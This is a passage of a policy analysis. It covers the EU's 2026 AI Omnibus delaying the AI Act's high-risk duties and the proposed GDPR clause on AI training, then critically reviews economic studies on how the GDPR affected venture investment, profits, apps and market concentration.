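The Commission refused the next day. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) noted that several EU governments had also pressed for a pause. The spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." According to the European Commission's transcript, he explained that the deadlines were in the law. That was correct, because the Commission cannot suspend a regulation on its own. It can propose an amendment, and it did so four and a half months later.

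The Commission kept to its refusal to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which started on 2 August 2025 as planned. It published the Code a week after the letter. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, whose heads had signed the letter, also signed the Code. The standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

### The start-ups' requests

Start-up groups made more detailed requests that autumn. The European AI Forum, which had also signed the July letter, sent the Commission a submission dated 14 October, *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), that asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months. The Forum said that applying the standards would take at least a year, so even standards published in early 2026 would come too late for August 2026.

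The Forum also wanted to change particular articles. It saw no need for providers to register systems that are exempt from the high-risk group. A company that completes a sandbox, a supervised test scheme, gets a written confirmation that counts only as evidence, and the Forum wanted the law to presume that the product complies. It also wanted companies to be able to use sensitive data to look for bias whenever this is "necessary", the GDPR's usual term, and not only when it is "strictly necessary".

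### From the proposal to the law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus along with the wider Digital Omnibus on data and privacy laws. *AI Act changes*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, mentions "intense lobbying" to delay the high-risk duties. *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, a Reuters report (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025), linked the delay to "Big Tech pushback". The official reason, in the preamble to the final law, is that the standards and the national authorities were late.

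Industry pressure and the lack of standards probably both explain the delay. The EU postponed the duties that had no standards yet but refused to postpone those for general-purpose models, for which the Code of Practice was ready. Companies seem to have succeeded where the facts supported them, though without their pressure the Commission might have let the deadline pass.

The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available, but by no more than 16 months, according to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). It expected the changes to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, CIO Dive reported. That estimate also covers proposed changes to the data laws that the EU has not yet made.

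Civil society groups opposed the plan. Some, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that it could weaken oversight and delay the high-risk rules without a clear timeline, EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package* reports. The national governments adopted their position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that both positions replaced the flexible start with fixed dates. This change addressed the complaint about the timeline but not the objection to any delay.

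By then almost nobody in the negotiations disputed the postponement, but the talks collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours. According to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026), the negotiators disagreed over whether the AI Act should cover high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that they reached a deal on 7 May, after nine more hours. The deal removed machinery from the Act's direct scope but kept the other products in it.

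The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the governments on 29 June, according to Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026). The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

### What companies asked for and what they got

| Request | Result in the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk duties | 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 months for AI in regulated products |
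| Two-year pause for general-purpose models | Refused |
| No high-risk duties until the standards are final | Refused; the dates are fixed |
| AI in regulated products to follow each sector's own law | Granted for machinery; possible relief for other products |
| Drop or clarify the duty on staff understanding of AI | A weaker duty |
| No registration of exempt systems | Refused, but the form is shorter |
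| Sensitive data for bias tests where "necessary" | Still "strictly necessary", but more companies may use it |
| Presumption of compliance after a sandbox | Refused |
| Labels only for high-risk or misleading AI output | Refused; older generators got four more months to add machine-readable marks |
| A single assessment for the GDPR and the AI Act | Still two, but companies may reuse parts of one in the other |

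The machinery change saves manufacturers from following two laws at once, but the substance of their duties remains because matching requirements will be added to the machinery rules. For other products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which AI Act duties it can limit because the sector's own law already protects people equally well. Makers of those products do not yet know how much relief they will get.

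The Omnibus also responds to a complaint from Tiplu, a hospital software company. Its head of compliance wanted existing medical device assessors to check the AI requirements too. Assessors authorised under a sector's law may now check those requirements if they meet certain conditions. But this permission lasts 18 months, until January 2028, and the duties for such products don't start until August 2028. It helps manufacturers that want a certificate early, while other manufacturers depend on assessors getting their new authorisation in time.

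Small mid-caps, the slightly larger firms whose maximum fines the Omnibus lowered for most breaches, also get the simplified documentation form and priority access to the EU-wide sandbox. The Commission argued that a growing company should not face the rules for large enterprises as soon as it stops being small. The change to the quality management system, the largest item in most cost estimates, matters more to start-ups. Before July, only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could set up parts of the system in a simplified way. Now all small and medium-sized firms can, unless they have partner or linked companies under the EU's definition. The Lisbon start-up has twelve staff, so it would not have qualified under the old text. The Commission still has to explain which parts can be simplified, and until then nobody can say how much money this saves.

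More companies may now use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The Omnibus extends it to their customers and to companies with other AI systems, if the bias could harm people's health, safety or rights. A company must still first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, must not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The Lisbon start-up can already test its software on these terms, but it can't send the data to an outside specialist.

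The Omnibus also lets the AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox, but only for systems that the Office supervises. The Polish authority supervises the Kraków firm, so the firm would have to apply to a national sandbox. The Omnibus gave member states an extra year to open those, until August 2027. A company that waits for one could have only four months of supervised testing before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

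Industry welcomed the new deadlines, according to ITPro, but lobbyists still wanted more. In July, Daniel Friedlaender, head of the European office of the lobby group CCIA, told ITPro that the Commission's digital proposals had been "only the bare minimum" and that the Parliament and the governments were weakening them. His criticism has some basis in the AI Omnibus, where lawmakers restored the registration duty and the word "strictly", both of which the Commission had been willing to drop. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who negotiated for the Parliament, was more positive. In the Parliament's press release on the May deal, she said the rules were now "more workable in practice".

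### Where the law became stricter

Industry had not asked for the new ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament made it a central demand after users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Commission had also proposed giving older generators extra time, until February 2027, to add machine-readable marks, but the negotiators shortened this to 2 December 2026.

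For the systems it supervises, the AI Office gained the power to inspect company premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. These powers will mostly affect large firms that build products on their own models.

Another tightening of the law may help small companies. Once the high-risk duties start, suppliers of AI models and components must agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system what information and technical help they will provide. The original Act contained this rule, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking it. If the Lisbon start-up built its CV software on a rented language model, it would then be in a stronger position when it asked the model's owner for documentation. BMW and others had complained in interviews about depending on suppliers for such information.

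### Companies that prepared early

The delay benefits companies that had not prepared. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment technology company Empion had already complained that early starters were at a disadvantage, and the postponement extended that disadvantage by 16 months. The CEPS study estimates that maintaining a quality management system costs €71,400 a year, so a company that had one ready for August 2026 would pay about €95,000 to maintain it before its competitors were required to have one. Some of that spending would still improve its software and reassure its customers.

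Changing rules also make planning harder. In its policy priorities for 2026, The App Association told EU policymakers that "policy volatility" affects small firms' product plans and costs, and that investors treat it as an additional risk. In the same letter, it asked the EU to delay the high-risk duties until the standards were final. These positions are compatible, since a firm can reasonably want rules to be stable and to know what they are before it has to follow them.

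The reply to firms that started early is that they would have had to comply without standards if the deadline had not moved. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a status report by Denmark's standards body, lists eight AI standards, none of which had been published by 10 July 2026, three weeks before the old deadline. National bodies had approved only the one on quality management. The draft on risk management was open for public comment until 30 July and the one on logging until 20 August, after the old deadline for providers to start keeping logs. The drafts on bias and data quality were due to go out for comment in September.

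Given those dates, the EU had a strong case for postponing, but it handled the postponement badly. A founder who believed Regnier in July 2025 and hired a compliance officer spent money that a rival saved by betting on a delay. The delay became certain only a few days before the deadline.

The same thing could happen again, because the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. A start-up that needs a year to apply a standard would have to begin in December 2026 to be ready for December 2027, and a draft that went out for comment in September is unlikely to be final by now. The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale is due only in September 2027. If companies come to expect another extension, the careful ones will lose out again.

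### Training AI on personal data

The wider Digital Omnibus is still a proposal. The clause AI developers care most about concerns "legitimate interest", a legal ground in the GDPR for using personal data without consent. Companies often rely on it when they train models on personal data, but whether it covers AI training is disputed.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for using personal data to develop and run AI, as long as people have an unconditional right to opt out, according to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm criticised the draft because member states could still require consent, which would leave companies with different rules in different countries.

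By July 2026, the clause was no longer in the text, according to ITPro. Ireland, which took over the chair of the national governments' negotiations that month, brought it back. The privacy group noyb described a leaked Irish draft in *KI* (2026). On 6 October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the governments were close to agreement but the camps in the Parliament remained far apart.

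The governments adopted their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many providers already do this, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour. People would keep the right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The governments also asked the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms.

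Companies did less well on the definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to take pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, largely out of the GDPR's scope. According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, EU governments kept the existing definition and instead proposed clearer standards for pseudonymisation.

Privacy advocates and industry were both dissatisfied. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb called the training clause "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments were backing away from simplifying the GDPR. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Rudl reported that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

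The Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The AI Omnibus took four months from the Parliament's vote to entry into force, with broad agreement on its main point and a deadline that nobody wanted to miss. At the same speed, the training clause would become law in June 2027, but the Parliament is much more divided on it.

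## What did the GDPR do to investment, start-ups and profits?

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can measure their effect yet. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to compare the years before and after, which is why critics of the AI Act often cite it. According to the think tank EPICENTER's paper *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), the GDPR led to fewer app launches and venture capital deals, and the AI Act will add even more complexity. The blog Silicon Continent adds that the GDPR has hindered AI in particular by making training data more expensive to store and process.

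The GDPR binds far more companies than the AI Act's high-risk rules will, so findings about its effects may not carry over. Jia, Jin and Wagman, who did the best-known GDPR research, wrote in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021) that their results are difficult to generalise, and gave California's privacy law as an example of one that works differently.

### How economists measure the effect of a law

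Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. The number of venture capital deals rises and falls for many reasons, so comparing Europe before and after May 2018 would be misleading. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law affects with the change in a similar group that it does not affect. The numbers below are invented.

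| Deals per month | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European start-ups | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| American start-ups | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| European start-ups, had they kept pace with American ones | 100 | 120 | +20% |

Europe had 90 deals, 10% fewer than before. It would have had 120 if its deals had grown at the American rate, so the method puts the effect of the law at −25%. If American deals had grown by 40% and European ones by 5%, the estimate would still be −25%, even though Europe would have had more deals than before. Many people who quote these studies miss that the estimate is relative to American growth.

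The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Economists check whether they did so before the law, but that check cannot detect another event that affected one group at the same time as the law.

### Fewer venture deals

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman published their first results six months after the GDPR began to apply, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). They used Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, to count weekly deals in American states and in 24 EU countries, including the United Kingdom. After the GDPR took effect, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. They also estimated that the youngest ventures would lose between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs. That range is wide, and they had only four months of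 data from after the law took effect.

Politicians and lobbyists usually quote the later version, which appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2021. By then the economists had added a second database and extended the period to cover January 2014 to April 2019. They found 26.1% fewer monthly deals for EU ventures than for American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher. A comparison with the rest of the world, mainly Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea, gave a similar result.

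Deals fell most where complying with a data law should cost the most. They fell by about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data, by 30.3% for ventures up to three years old, and by 34% for early funding stages. A general European slump would not obviously hit data companies hardest, but an American boom in data companies would produce the same pattern.

Jia and colleagues reported that first funding rounds, which help companies get started, fell by 17.8%. The drop was 22.7% for ventures that sell to consumers and 12.4% for those that sell to businesses. Deal counts can show a fall in the number of companies started, which a survey of founders cannot.

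*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* reports much smaller effects after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after it began to apply in 2018. The paper suggests that investors were reacting to uncertainty, since many start-ups depend on platforms such as Google, Facebook and Apple, which revealed how they would apply the GDPR only around May 2018. If investors treat the AI Act the same way, most of any retreat from high-risk start-ups would come around December 2027, and funding figures from 2024 to 2026 would not show it.

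The effect was largest in the first six months, and some of it persisted through the next six. The 2021 article's data end there, so they do not show how long the damage lasted.

### American investors in European start-ups

Europe depends on foreign money more than the United States does. Venture capital investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by NBER, an American research organisation. NBER also circulated *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, April 2025 version), which examined 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 and sorted them by where the lead investor was based. The lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the vetting.

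| Deals in European start-ups, relative to American ones | Number of deals | Money invested |
|---|---|---|
| Led by a US investor | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| Led by an EU investor | −13.0% | −4.5% |
| US investors only | −19.3% | −15.2% |
| EU investors only | −8.8% | −5.7% |

European investors probably pulled back too, though less than Americans did. Jia and colleagues treated the falls in deals led by EU investors as statistically insignificant, meaning chance could plausibly explain them. But the fall of 13.0% only just misses the usual threshold, and the falls in deals with only EU investors are statistically significant. Among American-led deals, they found larger falls for data-related ventures (about 25%, against 15% for others) and for ventures that had never raised money before (23%, against 16% for repeat investments).

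Part of the effect wore off. American investors made up to 26% fewer deals in Europe during the GDPR's first ten months, but only about 15% fewer by the end of 2019. They seem to have adapted, partly by joining deals that Europeans led. The paper's figure for the rise in these joint deals is doubtful, however. It appears as 37% in one place and 37 percentage points in another, but the estimate in the paper's table implies a rise of about eight points at most.

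Jia and colleagues calculated that Europe lost $1.58 billion of American-backed investment a year, which NBER rounded to $1.6 billion. They estimated that the money invested in deals with any American participant fell by about 10%, then multiplied that by the average monthly sum and the number of countries. The 95% confidence interval around the 10% implies a yearly loss of anywhere from about zero to $3.1 billion.

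The current version of the paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a "triple difference". This method measures how far data-heavy industries fell behind other industries in Europe, then subtracts the same gap in the United States. The main result is a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that involved American investors but no European ones, in the European industries most exposed to the GDPR. The abstract no longer gives the falls of 20.6% and 13% or the loss of $1.6 billion.

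The new figure is close to the old one for deals with only US investors, but it measures the difference between data-heavy and data-light industries. This comparison deals with the most obvious alternative explanations, Brexit and a weak European economy, because those should have hurt data-light start-ups too. But it also removes any harm that the GDPR did to all European start-ups alike, so the 19.2% does not show how much money Europe lost in total.

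### How fewer deals became less money

In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington claimed in *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology* that venture capital investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR. It cited *The Constitution of Innovation* (2025), an essay by the economists and lawyers Garicano, Holmström and Petit. The figure matches the 26.1% fall that Jia, Jin and Wagman found in the *number* of deals. Silicon Continent correctly quotes it as a fall in deals.

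The difference matters because estimates of the money vary much more than estimates of the number of deals.

| Version | Data after May 2018 | Number of deals | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2018 | 4 months | −17.6% | −39.6% per deal |
| Journal article, 2021 | 11 months | −26.1% | −33.8% per deal |
| US-led deals, April 2025 | 19 months | −20.6% | −13.2% in total |
| US investors without EU partners, data-exposed industries, current version | 19 months | −19.2% | No figure in the abstract |

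The 33.8% figure comes from *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, a press release from the Data Catalyst Institute, which supported the research and drew lessons from it for American privacy laws.

The April 2025 figures imply that the American-led deals that still went ahead were about 9% larger on average, whereas the earlier studies found deals had shrunk by more than a third. Both could be right, because a few very large deals largely determine the total. In the 2018 data, the average European deal raised about $22 million, but half of all deals raised less than $1.42 million. A law could therefore shrink the typical start-up's funding round while hardly changing the total Europe receives.

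The April 2025 estimates provide a rough check on the 26% loss that ITIF reported. Weighting them by the usual volume of American-led and European-led deals gives about 15% fewer deals and 9% less money for European start-ups as a whole, and 9% is about a third of ITIF's figure. The weighting is crude because each group of deals has its own American comparison.

Earlier quotations were less accurate. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen by more than 50 percent* (2018) apparently multiplied two results from the first draft, since 17.6% fewer deals, each raising 39.6% less, would cut the total by about half. The draft had measured a gap relative to the United States over four months, but ITIF presented it as an absolute fall. In 2021, AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported a 36% drop in investment.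 That number does not appear in the journal's press release, but IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, repeated it in a news item, *Academic report*.

In September 2025, ITIF (2025) correctly separated the 21% fall in American-led deals from the 13% fall in money invested, and mentioned that the effect had weakened. But three months later it published the 26% claim alongside a $1.21 trillion transatlantic gap in venture capital between 2015 and 2024, a period that includes more than three years before the GDPR applied. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation also produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act.

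### Are American start-ups a fair comparison?

American start-ups that serve people in the EU also have to follow the GDPR. Bessen and colleagues surveyed AI start-ups, most of them American, and found that those with customers in Europe were more likely to create jobs for GDPR work or to move staff and money to it. If the law also put off investors in American start-ups, the studies understate the harm to Europe. Suppose the American start-ups in the invented table lost ten deals a month because of the GDPR. Without it they would have had 250, a rise of 25%, and Europe would have needed 125 to grow at the same rate. Europe's true loss would then be 28% rather than 25%.

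The opposite error occurs when investors move deals from one continent to the other. Suppose the GDPR moved 20 of the deals in the table from Europe to America. Without the GDPR, Europe would have had 110 deals and America 220, so both would have grown by 10%. The GDPR would then have cut European deals by 18%, but the method still gives 25%, because it counts each moved deal once as a European loss and again as American growth.

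There are signs of such a shift. In a chart that NBER describes, American investors' monthly deals in American ventures rise from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR, while their deals in European ventures fall from about 80 to 50. Much of the widening gap comes from American growth. Some of that growth may be money that would otherwise have gone to Europe, and some would have happened without any European law.

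The comparison with the rest of the world helps a little, since a purely American boom would not affect it. But start-ups in Israel or India also sell to Europeans, so the GDPR may have affected them too. Brexit also complicates the older versions, which count the United Kingdom as part of the EU. Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that finding a suitable control group is one of the main difficulties in the field.

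These errors bias the estimates in different directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. It seems fairly safe to conclude that investors became warier of European start-ups, since comparisons with the United States, with other countries and between industries all suggest this, but the exact percentage looks unreliable.

### Profits and sales

A widely known claim is that the GDPR cut company profits by 8% and sales by 2%. It comes from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper by three Oxford economists. They used company accounts for 2011 to 2020 from 61 countries and included only firms that had patents.

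Because the GDPR also binds some American firms, they compared industries by the share of output each sold to the EU before the law, rather than comparing Europe with America. A software industry that sells a lot to Europe should be hurt more than one that sells little there, wherever it is based. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average firm, while large ones such as Google and Facebook showed no clear loss. "Small" meant fewer than 500 staff, double the limit for a small or medium-sized firm under the AI Act.

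The published article's conclusions are much more cautious. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) counted only sales to European households, since business customers give companies less personal data. They also left European firms out of the main sample, because the European economy would affect those firms' results directly, and adjusted for changes in European demand. With these changes, the average effects on profits and sales were both too small to distinguish from zero. Profits fell only in information and communication technology, by 2.1% among firms with high exposure to European consumers, and those firms' sales did not change.

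The 8% and 2% figures therefore come from a draft that two of its three authors have replaced. Frey and Presidente also say they "do not necessarily interpret" the link between the GDPR and company results as causal.

The likely explanation for the lower profits is the cost of compliance, because sales would also have fallen if customers had stopped buying. One-off expenses and spending on staff rose sharply at the exposed technology firms. Ordinary operating expenses barely changed, which is odd, since wages are normally a large part of them. The three figures come from different subsets of firms because many companies do not publish all their costs.

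Profits had already begun to fall in 2017, when companies were preparing for the GDPR, and the effect was no longer detectable from 2019. Frey and Presidente conclude that most of the costs were probably temporary, which is plausible for spending on new software and legal advice. However, only about 5% of their data come from 2019 and 0.3% from 2020, so even a lasting effect would have been harder to detect in those years.

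Small firms again seem to have done worse, but the evidence is thinner than in the draft. When firm size is measured by number of staff, small firms' loss was about two percentage points larger. When it is measured by assets, only small firms had a clear loss, and when it is measured by sales, size made no difference. The database also over-represents large, old and productive companies, and the sample excludes start-ups without patents.

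The main sample has no European firms, so the 2.1% strictly applies only to foreign companies that sell to Europeans. Frey and Presidente also found lower profits and unchanged sales when they looked only at firms in the EU, but they trust that result less.

An average like this also hides the effect on the companies with the most compliance work. If the Lisbon start-up's profit were a tenth of its turnover, maintaining a quality management system would cost more than a third of that profit. The AI Act concentrates its costs on fewer companies than the GDPR does, so it could severely affect some start-ups even if its average effect is small.

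### Apps that disappeared and apps that never came

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

The GDPR seems to have kept out good new apps as well as junk. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. If the law had mainly discouraged bad ideas, the number of successes should have fallen much less than the total. Many of the existing apps that left may have been junk that nobody used, since a developer with an abandoned game has little reason to update its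 privacy settings.

Janßen and colleagues then modelled the app market to estimate the GDPR's long-term effect. In the model, the GDPR reduces app use, and the benefit people get from apps, by about a third. This is an estimate of where the market would settle and has not been observed. Users also gained some privacy because the remaining apps became less intrusive, but the economists did not estimate the value of that gain to compare it with the loss.

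The comparison group is the weak point because few apps were clearly outside the law. Google Play sells to the whole world, and an Indian or American developer whose app reaches Europeans has to follow the GDPR. The result therefore depends heavily on timing. Google, Apple and other platforms tightened their own rules for developers around May 2018, as Jia and colleagues noted, and any effect of those changes would appear in the same figures. Some of the tightening was a response to the GDPR, so it is hard to say how much of its effect to attribute to the law. The data also stop in October 2019, too early to tell whether the number of new apps recovered.

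The study counts apps from developers everywhere, so it does not show whether Europeans lost more than Americans. A worldwide loss of new apps would hurt users and developers on both sides of the Atlantic. The study is still often cited as evidence that regulation makes Europe fall behind America.

### How start-ups adapted, and who gained

Start-ups complied with the GDPR by moving resources away from other work. Besides the new jobs that Bessen and colleagues found, Martin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the law had led start-ups to abandon products and had cut off access to data they needed to develop AI. Frey and Presidente cite both studies. The healthcare start-up that gave up its blood-supply tool is one example of an abandoned product.

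Other companies changed what they invented. According to Frey and Presidente, Blind and colleagues linked the GDPR to fewer radical innovations and more small improvements. Frey and Presidente's own study found more privacy technology patents among foreign firms that had relied on European digital suppliers, but no change in the total number of patents. One of the new patents covers a program that manages people's consent to sharing their data. Frey and Presidente doubt that such inventions will make companies more productive, because a better way of complying may only add to costs.

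Companies that sold compliance were the clearest winners. IAPP reported that European start-ups working on privacy, security and data security received 50% more investment after the GDPR. Wagman, who had measured the fall in other deals, called privacy and security "potential long-term countervailing effects". The AI Act could create a similar market for companies that test, document and certify AI systems. That would benefit European technology, but the Lisbon start-up would be among the customers paying for these services.

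## What did the GDPR do to data use and competition, and how sound is the evidence?

Critics of the GDPR also say that it strengthened Google and Facebook, the companies that worry EU regulators most. They argue that a large company can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers, as with the AI Act's quality management systems. The blog Silicon Continent compares the GDPR to an order that everyone who makes cookies must buy a $1 million machine, which Google can afford but a local bakery cannot.

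Suppose two firms each charge websites €1,000 a year for visitor statistics. A new law costs each firm €200,000 a year, and each adds that cost to its prices. A firm loses 1% of its customers for every 1% it adds to its price.

| | Large firm | Small firm | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers before the law | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the law per customer | €22 | €200 | |
| Customers after the law | 8,800 | 800 | 9,600 |
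| Market share before | 90% | 10% | |
| Market share after | 91.7% | 8.3% | |

Both firms lose 200 customers and the market shrinks by 4%, yet the large firm's share grows from 90% to about 92%. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The index is close to zero for a market of many tiny firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. Here it rises from 8,200 (90² + 10²) to about 8,470.

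### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use other companies' technology for advertising, visitor statistics, video or fonts. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts those companies' servers. Researchers can record these contacts, so economists know more about this industry than about any other that the GDPR affects.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from twelve months before the GDPR began to apply until six months after. The average site contacted about 16 outside domains, about seven of which placed a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same browser later. The researchers grouped the sites by owner and audience location and estimated the sudden change in May 2018 for each group.

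| Owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that place cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU owner, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Owner elsewhere, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Both elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The total number of contacts soon resumed its old growth, but contacts that placed cookies stayed lower wherever the law applied.

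Google lost contacts too, though fewer than its rivals. Its share of all contacts between websites and suppliers rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and the concentration index rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7%. Google's share rose by 1.4 points in visitor statistics and 0.4 in advertising, but fell by 1.1 points in video players. These are shares of contacts, not revenue, so they don't show how much more money Google earned.

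Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found a much bigger rise in concentration. One week after the GDPR began to apply, the more than 27,000 popular websites they studied used 15% fewer suppliers, and the concentration index was 17% higher. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

According to *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), an earlier full text of the study, the researchers scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them look like a visitor from France. The average number of suppliers per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, then returned to its old level. The 17% increase in concentration was a rise from 146 to 171 points, which looks trivial on a scale that ends at 10,000.

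But the index is so low only because it counts Google's services, such as Analytics and the advertising platform, as separate suppliers. Goldberg's *Balancing act*, a summary for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, puts Google's combined share at 28.8% before the law and 31.9% just after. A company with a 28.8% share adds 829 points to the index. Counting each company once would give roughly 860 points before the law and 1,050 after, a rise of about 190 points.

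The index also combines sellers of fonts, video and advertising, which do not compete with one another. Within single lines of business, it rose from 4,116 to 4,355 points in visitor statistics, from 4,251 to 4,412 in social media and from 348 to 436 in advertising. Of these three, only advertising was still clearly more concentrated by December 2018, by 6%.

The two teams visited websites from different places, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Peukert and colleagues collected their main data through servers in California, so some websites may have shown them an American version of the page. They also fitted trend lines through six months of data, which smooths out a short dip. Johnson and colleagues visited websites from France and measured the change in the week when it was largest.

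### Why the small suppliers lost

Johnson and colleagues studied websites that used both the leading supplier in a category and a rival, then dropped one of the two. These sites kept Google's platform 98.9% of the time in advertising, Google Analytics 93.5% of the time in visitor statistics, and Facebook 87.2% of the time in social media. Without Google and Facebook, the concentration index would have fallen by 6%.

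All this happened within about a week, too fast for fixed costs to have ruined the small suppliers. SIEPR also rules out suppliers leaving the market as the cause. The website studies therefore do not test the argument about the cookie machine. They instead support Peukert and colleagues' explanation that websites keep the suppliers that seem most likely to survive a legal challenge, because under the GDPR a website can be jointly liable for what its suppliers do with personal data. The forklift maker Jungheinrich reasoned similarly when it trusted Microsoft and Adobe with the AI Act more than it trusted smaller software vendors.

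Company accounts provide better evidence for fixed costs. Small technology firms seem to have lost more profit than large ones, although that result depends on how one measures size.

Consent does not explain the rise in concentration in the first week under the GDPR, even if large companies obtain it more easily because people know them and one click can cover many services. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 19.8% on sites with a privacy pop-up and by 16.5% on sites without one, increases they regard as too similar for consent to be the cause.

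Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably use personal data, compared with 6% among other suppliers. The result for privacy is mixed, because fewer companies were collecting Europeans' data but the largest ones held a bigger share of it.

### People who refuse tracking

In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied what people did once they could refuse data collection. Their data came from a company that works for online travel agencies around the world, predicting which visitors will buy and showing adverts from rival agencies to the rest. They compared major European countries with countries outside the GDPR, before and after May 2018.

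The company saw about 12.5% fewer cookies. The people who remained were 8% more trackable, meaning the company was more likely to see the same identifier again. Its advertising revenue dropped immediately, but advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, and the overall fall in revenue was not statistically significant. Its predictions did not get significantly worse either.

A small example shows why the remaining visitors became easier to follow. Suppose ten people each visit a travel site three times. Eight keep their cookies, and two delete theirs after every visit, so the company sees 14 identifiers, of which only eight reappear. If those two people refuse tracking, the company sees only the eight that reappear. The number of identifiers has fallen by 43% but the number of people tracked by only 20%, so the 12.5% drop in the travel data probably overstates how many people refused.

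Aridor and colleagues think this explanation fits the advertisers' higher bids better than the alternative, that occasional visitors refuse consent more often. It also implies that people who protect their privacy make everyone else easier to predict, which could harm the others if sellers used the data to charge them more.

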